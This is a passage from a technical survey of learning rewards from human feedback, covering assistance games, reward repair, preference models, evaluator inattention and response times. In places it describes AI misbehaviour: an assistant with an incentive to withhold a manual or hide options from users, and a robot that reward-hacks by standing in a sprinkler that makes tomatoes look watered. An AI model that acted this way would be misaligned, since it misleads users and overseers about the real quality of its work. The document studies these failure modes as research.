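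A human who played optimally could remove this incentive by using the choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since people would have to agree on the code and then ignore which machine they wanted. Letting the human state the preference is more natural. With free communication in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes observations at face value and the assistant hides nothing. A channel from the assistant to the human isn't enough on its own, because only the human knows the preference.

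The remaining reason applies even when neither player has private information. A human has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal chance. A full manual explains which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary explains only which is right. For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, the average rewards are

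full manual: ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) ≈ 3.862

summary: 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.928

A human who reads the manual sometimes learns that the choice of setting hardly matters, and in those cases chooses wrongly 27% of the time. A human who reads the summary expects the right setting to be worth 4 and chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. This incentive would disappear if the human never made mistakes, but adding a message channel would not remove it.

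The result in this example comes from modelling human choices with a sigmoid, under which people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by the difficulty of reading a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include length. The result also depends on β. At β = 0.1 the manual is better, at 2.60 against 2.39. Whether real assistants have this incentive depends on how real people make mistakes, and the paper includes no experiments with people.

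### How much to hide

Hiding something can also destroy information that only the human has. To study this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shop with five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, the ones it expects to be worst, and the human chooses among the rest by the quality they can see.

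When the assistant saw two products' qualities and the human chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products and so make the choice itself. With a more careful human, it did better to hide fewer. Working out the averages for the two extremes gives:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
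| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the simulations, hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and it became more worthwhile as the assistant saw more. If the assistant sees all five qualities and the human always picks the best-looking product, it does best to hide two or three products, which gives an average of 1.42.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Users rarely know the policy, so they can't tell a list edited for their benefit from one edited to win their approval. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference, which would at least make the two cases easier to tell apart.

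### Starting from a flawed objective

A system that asks questions also needs to decide what to ask. The designer can narrow this down by writing a rough objective and using people's answers to correct it. This suits a designer who knows roughly what people want but can't specify it fully.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It leaves the written reward in place and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, the system trains a policy on the corrected reward, runs it alongside a *reference policy* that behaves acceptably but not especially well, and asks which runs are better. The loss it minimises is

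preference loss + λ₁ × (g² on pairs the written reward ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (g² on the better run of pairs it ranked wrongly)

where each g² is an average. The second term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The third makes it cheaper to lower the value of the bad run than to raise the value of the good one, because designers' mistakes often consist of rewarding something too much.

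In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test tasks, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. A sprinkler square makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not, and the written reward counts them as watered. Suppose this reward gives 10 to standing in the sprinkler, 8 to watering every tomato and 3 to the reference policy, which waters a few. The true values are 0, 8 and 3. The robot stands in the sprinkler, and the evaluator prefers the reference run. If the learner lowers the sprinkler's reward below 3, watering every tomato has the highest value and the robot does that next. If it instead raised the reference run's reward above 10, the robot would copy the reference policy and leave the other tomatoes dry. The researchers saw much the same result when they removed the two extra terms.

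They tested the method on this grid and on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. After two rounds of corrections, it clearly outperformed all the alternatives on three of the four tasks, and on traffic it matched a learner that started from nothing. By the end it matched or beat every alternative on all four, and its policies were always better than the reference policy. On the tomato grid, after 1,800 comparisons, the learner that started from nothing still rewarded the robot for entering any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one.

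The repair can stop too early. Suppose the written reward overvalues a policy that waters half the tomatoes. Once the repaired reward no longer favours the sprinkler, the robot adopts that policy and does better than the reference policy. The evaluator's answers now agree with the written reward, so nothing prompts a further correction. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

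More importantly for an evaluator with a partial view, the researchers generated all the answers from the true reward, so their simulated evaluator could always tell a watered tomato from one that merely looked watered. A person who couldn't tell would prefer the sprinkler run, and their answers would confirm the designer's mistake. With this method, people have fewer questions to answer, but they still need a good view of what they are judging.

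### The price of a better view

The most obvious drawback of these methods is how much of evaluators' time they take. The repair method used 361 comparisons per round on the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 on the insulin task and 6,241 on the lockdown task. At one minute per comparison, a single round of the lockdown task would take a person about 104 hours. Hindsight simulation adds an outcome to read before each judgement, and full inspections are time-consuming by definition. A system can learn a little more from each answer, for example by recording how long the evaluator took to give it, but someone still has to look at the behaviour.

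Assistance games are also hard to solve. Finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so the worst-case solving time grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size. If the players share all their private information, the game becomes an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. Emmons and colleagues note that this problem is probably easier to solve, which is another argument for open communication.

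Fixing the human's policy in advance also reduces the game to a single-agent problem, though not necessarily an easy one. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant with memory, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave a simulated human no help. The paper instead adapts AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal policies in a repeated version of the game. The general hardness result therefore doesn't rule out useful assistants, but it does mean that theorems about optimal play may not describe the assistants people can build.

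The assistant also depends on the human playing as it expects. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant can infer from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. In the example with two CPU machines, picking the first could mean the human likes its brand, or could be the agreed code for preferring GPUs. An assistant that expects the code will misread a human who is simply choosing a computer, and may later pick the wrong kind of machine for them.

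## What a judgement refers to

Suppose someone watching Robotaxi presses a "good" button as the bus turns towards a passenger. They may mean that the turn is valuable in itself, that it was the best move available, that a pickup will probably follow, or that the turn is better than what the bus usually does. A designer using any of the four approaches must choose one of these meanings before converting the feedback into values. Each choice assumes that the evaluator understands something different about the task, the system and what happens next.

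### Four readings of the same two clips

In this example, two short clips each come from a run that ends a few moves after the clip does. In clip a, two passengers are within reach. The bus picks up one, then drives away from the other until it is too late to go back. In clip b, the only passenger within reach is behind a row of roadblocks. The bus hits a roadblock and ends up beside the passenger.

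Christiano and colleagues made the usual assumption, *summed reward*, which is that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Clip a contains a pickup, worth 6, and clip b contains a roadblock, worth −1, so under this assumption people prefer clip a.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people judge by *regret*, the distance from the best available behaviour:

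regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Here V*(s) is the most the bus can expect to earn from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it takes action a first. When the task involves no chance, the intermediate terms cancel:

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

At the start of clip a, the best possible result was 12, and the bus secured 6, so the clip's regret is 6. In clip b, the best possible result was 5, a pickup minus a roadblock, and the bus is still on course for it, so the clip's regret is 0.

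Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a third reading in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their *bootstrapped return* is the reward in the clip plus V(end), where V is the evaluator's forecast of the reward that will follow, which may be wrong. An evaluator with accurate forecasts gives clip a 6 + 0 = 6 and clip b −1 + 6 = 5. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use a variant in which people forecast how the policy they are watching will continue. They object that regret requires the evaluator to know the optimal behaviour, while this forecast only requires extrapolating from what the evaluator has seen.

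Finally, people may compare behaviour with the system's current skill. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model this with the *advantage* of an action:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The symbols mean the same as before, except that the bus follows its current policy π instead of the best one. When there is no randomness, the advantages in a clip add up to the reward in the clip + V^π(end) − V^π(start). If the bus usually misses both passengers in the situation of clip a, the clip scores 6. Once the bus has learned to collect both, the same clip scores 6 − 12 = −6. Suppose the bus already handles the situation in clip b perfectly, so clip b scores 0 throughout.

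| Reading | Clip a | Clip b | Probability of preferring a (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 6 | −1 | 0.97 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reward plus expected future value | 6 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Relative to skill, bus usually misses both | 6 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Relative to skill, bus usually collects both | −6 | 0 | 0.05 |

The readings agree if the evaluator compares complete runs that begin in the same state and involve no chance. Nothing follows the end of a run, and the starting state has the same value for both, so only the summed reward differs. This is one reason Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated comparisons of whole runs when they tested their repair method. They avoided labelling short clips by summed reward because such labels don't match human judgements. But long runs make it harder for a learner to work out which part earned the preference.

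Because of chance, the quality of a decision can differ from the quality of its outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so its regret is 0.9 whether or not it wins, but its summed reward is 99 if it wins.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage over summed reward. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so unlimited comparisons reveal the best policy even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. If people judge by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons between clips of equal length may not identify the best policy. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes none of those comparisons, but the robot would then get 1 per step and do best by never reaching the goal.

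### How people actually judge

To test which reading fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game, including what each event was worth in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips. The prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, and summed reward about 54%, so neither predicts a single answer well. But among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more, which summed reward cannot explain.

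With small batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, both always did, but the summed-reward model relied on extra clips that the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without those clips, it did worse than driving at random.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on earlier performance. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each trainer learned beforehand that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, then watched two episodes of matching behaviour. In the third episode every dog behaved identically, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour. Trainers gave feedback on each step using a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

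For the first step of that last episode, the average response was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, evaluators therefore praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. Summed reward and regret each predict that the response would not differ between the three groups.

The results do not fit the advantage formula exactly either. The alright dog repeated its usual behaviour, so its advantage was zero, yet trainers punished it, and their responses to it did not differ significantly from those to the good dog. Perhaps they judged it against the behaviour they wanted as well as against its past behaviour, or had lost patience after seeing the same detour twice.

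The formula explains why a trainer might reverse their feedback. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the system nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about 5, so the trainer would praise it. Once the system nearly always picks the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5, so the trainer would criticise it. Praise for the best action also shrinks towards zero, because that action is no longer an improvement on what the system usually does. A learner that treats each response as a fixed score for the action can then unlearn correct behaviour, and MacGlashan and colleagues report such a case with TAMER on a robot. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to make the action more or less likely, so a response of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

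People's way of judging also depends on how the designer asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge in a chosen way without changing what they valued. Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret shifted preferences towards the displayed measure, although nobody told the participants to use it. Teaching people to calculate either measure also shifted their preferences towards it, but only the training in summed reward carried over to a different game. The researchers suspect fatigue kept the regret training from carrying over, and untrained people's preferences were already fairly close to those regret would predict.

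Changing the wording of the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret, with nine people in each group. People trained to use summed reward followed it more closely, but the learner got comparatively poor results from their answers, so closer agreement with a model does not guarantee a better objective. The researchers attribute the poor results to summed reward's failure to determine the objective.

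### When the learner assumes the wrong reading

Some mistakes about what a judgement refers to are fairly harmless. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) considered people who judge by regret and a learner that assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then recovers the optimal advantage, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Treating these numbers as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, which may be why the standard method works as well as it does.

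Small estimation errors are dangerous because they can add up. If the learner estimates the advantage of the best actions as 0.1 instead of 0 in a few neighbouring states, a bus that can circle through those states gains 0.1 per move for as long as it circles. The paper recommends simply choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, which avoids summing the errors.

The same paper reinterprets RLHF for chatbots. Developers usually score each answer as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the scores are really advantages, they already account for later turns, so developers don't need to assume γ = 0.

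Confusing a forecast with a reward can do far more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states. The ordinary state is worth 0, and the system usually has to wait there for a long time before it can move to a stepping stone, which is worth −1 per step. From there it can either stay or move to a goal worth M, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

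If M = 20 and the opening has a one in fifteen chance of coming at each step, the best policy completes a cycle in 17 steps on average and earns 19 per cycle, or about 1.1 per step. People who understand this like the stepping stone because it leads to the goal. If they compare single moves by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes they are comparing summed reward, the learner assigns the stepping stone a reward of 16.8 and the goal 18.9, relative to the ordinary state. Cycling then appears to earn about 2.1 per step and staying on the stepping stone 16.8, so the system stays there. It actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

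The people in this example make no mistake about the task. With these waiting times, the failure occurs for any M above about 1.08. It depends on the system being unable to revisit the goal often but able to linger in a useful intermediate state.

Marklund and Van Roy argue that assuming bootstrapped return is safer than assuming summed reward or regret. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can still recover the objective if people judge by summed reward, because it can set every forecast to zero. It also succeeds if people judge by regret and have correct beliefs about how the environment works. A learner that assumes either of those alternatives can fail when people judge by bootstrapped return.

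False beliefs about the future show the difference between regret and bootstrapped return. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure on the right, and the evaluator wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. They prefer a step to the left. A learner that assumes regret, and assumes the evaluator knows the map, concludes that there is something valuable at the left edge. With bootstrapped return, the learner can attribute the preference to the forecast V. It can tell V from reward because V counts only for the last state of a clip, while rewards count along the way. (The belief models discussed earlier dealt with mistakes about what had already happened.)

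Separating the two takes a lot of data. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the learner recovered the same objective from one person who knew the map and another who believed in the shortcut, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. Comparing clips that end in the same state reduces the number needed, because the forecasts cancel.

### Options the person did not know about

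A learner can have the right formula and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

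Freedman and colleagues call this *choice-set misspecification*. They simulated people who demonstrated the best route they knew across small grids containing lava, while the learner assumed that these people knew a different set of routes. The losses below compare the resulting policy with the one the learner would have chosen given the person's real options, so a negative loss means the wrong assumption produced a better policy.

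| Did the person know the best route? | Routes the learner assumed they knew | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not matter. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's set with the learner's turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero whenever the person would give the same demonstration from either set and both directions of error are equally likely. A particular error can still cause a large loss.

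Failures like the loss of 24.7 in the last row can happen when the person knows only bad routes and the learner's list of their options omits the ones they rejected. Suppose the person knows two long routes through lava and demonstrates the slightly less bad one. If the learner assumes that all their other options were shorter and had less lava, the demonstration is the worst route on its list, and it infers that the person likes long routes through lava. Including the rejected route would have given the learner some evidence against this. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, although they drew most of their option sets at random, and real people's blind spots may follow other patterns.

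Under the regret reading, showing both options in a pairwise comparison does not remove the problem, because the evaluator can only measure a clip against behaviour they know to be possible. An evaluator who does not notice the second passenger in clip a will think the clip flawless and have no reason to prefer clip b. A learner that assumes they saw both passengers will take their indifference as evidence that abandoning one carries no penalty.

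### Evaluators who are still learning

People may also be finding out what they want, or how a task works, while the algorithm learns from them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an algorithm can infer from such a person's choices, such as those of a viewer trying out film genres. How much it can infer depends on how the person learns.

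Suppose first that we know only that the person's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The algorithm can do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. With a fixed set of options, its total shortfall exceeds theirs by at most 1, however many choices they make. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find out how much the person likes each option. If a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, we learn that thrillers are their favourite, but not whether they like comedies almost as much.

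In the other model, the person's estimates become accurate but their choices stay Boltzmann-rational. Their mistakes are informative, as they were in comparisons of complete runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the algorithm can recover each option's value, up to a constant that it has to fix in advance, from how often the person chooses each option.

These theorems are about people choosing for themselves. An evaluator who learns while judging a system poses a harder problem, because their early and late answers may be based on different forecasts and different ideas of the best available behaviour. Pooling the answers would treat these differences as noise.

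Evaluators also form theories about how the system learns. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of agents at the beginning, middle and end of training. One agent had to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and another had to push medication to a target. The viewers gave no feedback, so they had no expectations about how the agents should respond to it.

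The participants' 832 statements fell into four themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Some people thought it was exploring, others that it was reasoning or not learning at all. People may be more forgiving of a wrong turn if they see it as exploration rather than a settled habit. The study did not test this, but its results suggest that interpreting a judgement relative to the agent's current skill requires using the skill people attribute to it, which may differ from its actual policy.

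### Measurements that would tell the readings apart

The data from the delivery game are evidence against summed reward, but they cannot show whether people judge decisions or prospects, because the game involved no chance and regret therefore equalled the loss in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. With ten people per group, no question moved preferences significantly towards the reading it was meant to encourage. One question, meant to make people think about where the vehicle ended up, moved them significantly towards regret instead.

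Four comparisons would separate the readings more directly:

| Comparison | Summed reward | Regret | Reward plus future value | Relative to skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start and reward, different end | No preference | Better end | Better end | Better end |
| Same reward and end, different start | No preference | Worse start | No preference | Worse start |
| Same decision, lucky or unlucky result | Lucky | No preference | Lucky | No preference |
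| Same clip, after poor or good performance | Same rating | Same rating | Same rating | Higher after poor |

The first two rows assume a task with no randomness and an evaluator whose forecasts agree about which positions are better. In the last row, the clip should run to the end of the task. Otherwise, an evaluator who has watched a poor performance may also expect less from the rest of the run, which would lower the rating under the variant used by Assmus and colleagues.

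Nobody seems to have made all four comparisons with the same people. Researchers who do so would need to keep the wording of the question fixed, since wording can shift the answers. Before people judge a clip, the researchers should also ask them what they think the system could do and what it will probably do next. The replies would show whether a surprising preference comes from a different way of judging or from an option the person didn't know about. Repeating some pairs at the end would show whether the evaluators had changed.

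## Details the evaluator overlooks

An evaluator who judges exactly as the learner assumes can still miss something visible on the screen. For example, someone watching two Robotaxi runs on the full map may not notice that the bus clipped a roadblock in one of them. This differs from hiding half the map, which could make two runs look identical however carefully the evaluator watched.

An evaluator's lapses in attention make answers less consistent if they are random noise, but more labels will average them out. More labels won't help if the lapses push the learned values in a particular direction, and will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong values. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that lapses generally cause bias when some differences are easier to notice than others.

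### Attention as a multiplier

Xing adds one term to the usual model of choice:

log odds of choosing a over b = η + β × (G(a) − G(b))

A learner inverts the sigmoid by calculating the log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The *default* η is the evaluator's tendency to pick one option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or is longer. So far β has been a single number for each evaluator, but here it is an *attention multiplier* that can differ from pair to pair. It is high when the evaluator readily notices what separates the options, and zero when they don't notice it at all.

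The idea comes from economic research on *rational inattention*, in which people decide how much effort to put into learning the facts before they choose. If κ is the effort needed for each unit of information, their choices follow a sigmoid with β = 1/κ, so a detail that is hard to check has little influence. Xing derives this formula only for a special case and otherwise assumes it for simplicity.

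In this model, a nearly even split can mean either that two runs are close in value or that the evaluator rarely notices the difference between them. If two runs differ in value by 4 and β is 0.5, the evaluator picks the better one 88% of the time. If β is 0.02, they pick it 52% of the time. But an evaluator with β = 0.5 would also pick the better run 52% of the time if the true difference were only 0.16. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 throughout will therefore mistake a serious fault that people rarely spot for a trivial one.

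Defaults can even make evaluators choose the worse option most of the time. Suppose one chatbot answer is worse than another by 4, β is 0.1, and evaluators lean towards the worse answer with η = 1 because it sounds more confident. They will choose it 65% of the time.

Lapses are harmless if β is low but equal for all pairs and there are no defaults, because only the scale of the learned values changes, and more labels do help. Defaults are harder to detect when evaluators in effect give each answer a fixed bonus for its style. The learner can then fit the data perfectly by valuing each answer at the bonus plus β times its true value, so a good fit is not evidence that the learned values are right.

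### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three options, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. They could be three answers to the same question. B and C might be drafts of one answer, with a glaring error in C. A might have a different structure, so comparing it with either draft would take careful reading.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds for the better answer |
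|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Here ε is a small positive number, so a majority prefers the better answer in every pair. A Bradley-Terry learner has to give each answer a single value. Fix C at 0, and let x be the value of A and y the value of B. If all three pairs are equally common and the log odds are small, fitting the model amounts to minimising

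(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The learner ranks B above A, even though A is better and most people who compared the two preferred it. B scores higher because nobody could miss that it is better than C, while A wins both its comparisons narrowly.

The reversal doesn't depend on ε being tiny. At ε = 0.4, the majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%, and the exact fit gives A a value of 0.98 and B 1.11. The learner approaches these values as the number of labels grows, so the error is bias.

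The ranking also depends on which pairs the designer shows. In the small-ε approximation, A would come first if the designer showed A with B more than twice as often as each other pair. A would also come first if nobody compared B with C, and B and C would then tie.

Summing the log odds around a loop of comparisons can reveal this kind of inconsistency. If every answer has a single value, the sum must be zero, because (x − y) + (y − 0) + (0 − x) = 0. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing proves that a single set of values can reproduce all the log odds exactly if and only if the sum around every loop is zero.

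### Why more labels don't settle it

A more flexible learner could estimate a separate multiplier and default for each pair, but Xing proves that comparisons cannot determine them. The learner can choose any values for the three answers and any multipliers, and still fit the data perfectly by setting each pair's default to the observed log odds minus the multiplier times the difference in value.

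If the learner knows that there are no defaults, it can tell from the majorities which answer in each pair is better. But it still learns only the order, as with the flawless evaluator discussed earlier, because any values in that order fit the feedback. For example, A, B and C could be worth 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0 with much smaller multipliers for the pairs that include A.

Even if the learner knows β and there are no defaults, inattention makes labels less useful. Suppose two options differ by δ and the learner has to work out which is better, with a probability of error of at most α. The number of labels n must satisfy

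n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For δ = 4, β = 0.02 and α = 0.05, this gives a theoretical minimum of 507 labels for a single pair. A simple majority vote would need about 1,700. Halving β quadruples the minimum, and at β = 0 no number of labels is enough.

If evaluators lean slightly towards the worse option by default, the problem changes from noise to bias. A lean of η = 0.1 outweighs the 0.08 that the true difference contributes to the log odds. A majority vote of 1,700 labels is then more likely to be wrong than right, and a vote of a million is almost certain to be wrong.

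Choosing comparisons carefully doesn't solve the problem. In the ordinary sigmoid model, pairs that split evaluators evenly are the most informative, so a learner might seek them out, but people will overlook the difference in some of them. If the difference is equally likely to be 4 or −4 and β is 0.02, one label gives only about 0.001 bits about which value is correct. Making the difference easier to see, as the white lines did for the robot hand, helps far more. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.2 would cut the minimum from 507 labels to 6.

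### Loops in real votes

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Xing divided the variation in the log odds into a part that a single score per model could explain and the remainder, which is *cyclic*. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Random variation alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The average cyclic share in these sets was 2.5%, and about 0.8% of the sets reached the observed share (p = 0.008).

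This is good evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes, but the mismatch is small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a rough correction for noise. The result also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted a tie as half a win for each model.

The cause of the cycles is less clear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says they arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons, which could happen even if voters noticed everything. The Arena data also combine votes from many people on many questions, and a group whose members disagree can produce cycles even if each member is consistent. Xing acknowledges that combining votes could explain the result, and describes the result as consistent with limited attention but not unique evidence for it.

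The test also can't detect a fixed bonus for style, because such bonuses cancel around every loop. For example, voters could all overrate confident answers without increasing the cyclic share.

### What response times can add

In a second study, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The slope relating this difference to the log odds of the choice, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants.

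A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose contained 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Each extra second people spent looking at a bar was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, that response time depends on difficulty, and that judging angles is not the same as expressing a preference.

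The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions, helps to show what response times can reveal. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold b. If the evidence favours the better option at an average rate v, then

P(better option) = σ(2bv), average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

A careful person with b = 1 and v = 0.2 picks the better option 60% of the time. A hasty person with b = 0.25 and v = 0.8 does too, but decides sixteen times as fast. A learner that records decision times can therefore tell a hasty choice from a close one.

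Response times still cannot reveal a difference that nobody noticed. Such a difference adds nothing to v, so in this model people take as long to decide as they would for a true tie. Xing more optimistically suggests that response times could separate near-ties from large differences that evaluators failed to resolve. In the bar experiment, however, the relevant difference was always visible, and nobody had to discover what to look for.

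Response times can also correct for disagreement between evaluators. Suppose 70% of people prefer x to y with strength v = 0.5, while 30% prefer y to x with v = 1.5. At b = 1, x gets 53% of the votes, although the average preference slightly favours y. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that stronger preferences produce faster answers. It proves that its estimate approaches the true average even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. In its experiments, the standard method, which uses choices alone, stopped improving while still wrong.

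*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about learners that must adapt to new kinds of evaluator from a few examples. Choices alone are not enough in general, but choices with response times are. Both papers' main results assume that everyone has the same threshold, which is a strong assumption because people differ in how careful they are.

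*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within one evaluator's answers, or within another similar group, and assumes only that faster answers there indicate stronger preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the standard learner's performance using 61–83% as much data. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include real response times.

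### Learning which moments counted

Robotics researchers have tried to infer which moments in a clip led to the evaluator's choice. The summed-reward model gives every moment equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, instead use

value of clip = Σ wₜ × rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at moment t, which can depend on what happened earlier in the clip, and wₜ is the weight of that moment in the judgement. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, learns both from the comparisons. The policy then trains on the rewards without the weights.

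Kim and colleagues provided the human labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 for each task. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, their method scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for the true reward. A model that took history into account but weighted all moments equally scored 24, which suggests that the weights helped, although the two networks also differed in design. In tasks with a robot arm, their method scored only slightly higher than the standard model, 75 against 73.

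In the examples the researchers examined, the weights peaked at moments a person might plausibly notice, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. But the training loss depends only on the weighted sum, so a larger weight can offset a smaller reward without changing the fit. The peaks therefore don't measure what the evaluators looked at.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a separate network trained to predict what happens next in the environment. They assume that people attend to the moments this network relies on. If the reward model predicts a return of Ĝ for a clip, and the network gives moment t a share αₜ of its attention, an extra loss term pulls the predicted reward at that moment towards αₜ × Ĝ.

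The method scored an average of 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for the best alternatives, and 0.59 on movement tasks, compared with 0.55. Spreading the return evenly over the clip did little better than the basic method, so how the return is divided seems to have mattered. All the labels came from a simulated evaluator that compared the true returns of the two clips, so there was no attention for the method to model.

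The extra term can also give bad events a positive target reward. A Robotaxi clip with a pickup (+6) and a crash (−5) has a return of 1. If the crash gets 40% of the network's attention, its target is +0.4. The learner can then treat crashes as bad only if the comparisons outweigh this term.

In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise the weights in Preference Transformer as hard to interpret and base their own weights on an expert demonstration. For each moment in a clip, they find the most similar moment in the demonstration and measure the distance dₜ between the two. The clip moment's weight is proportional to exp(−dₜ/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches.

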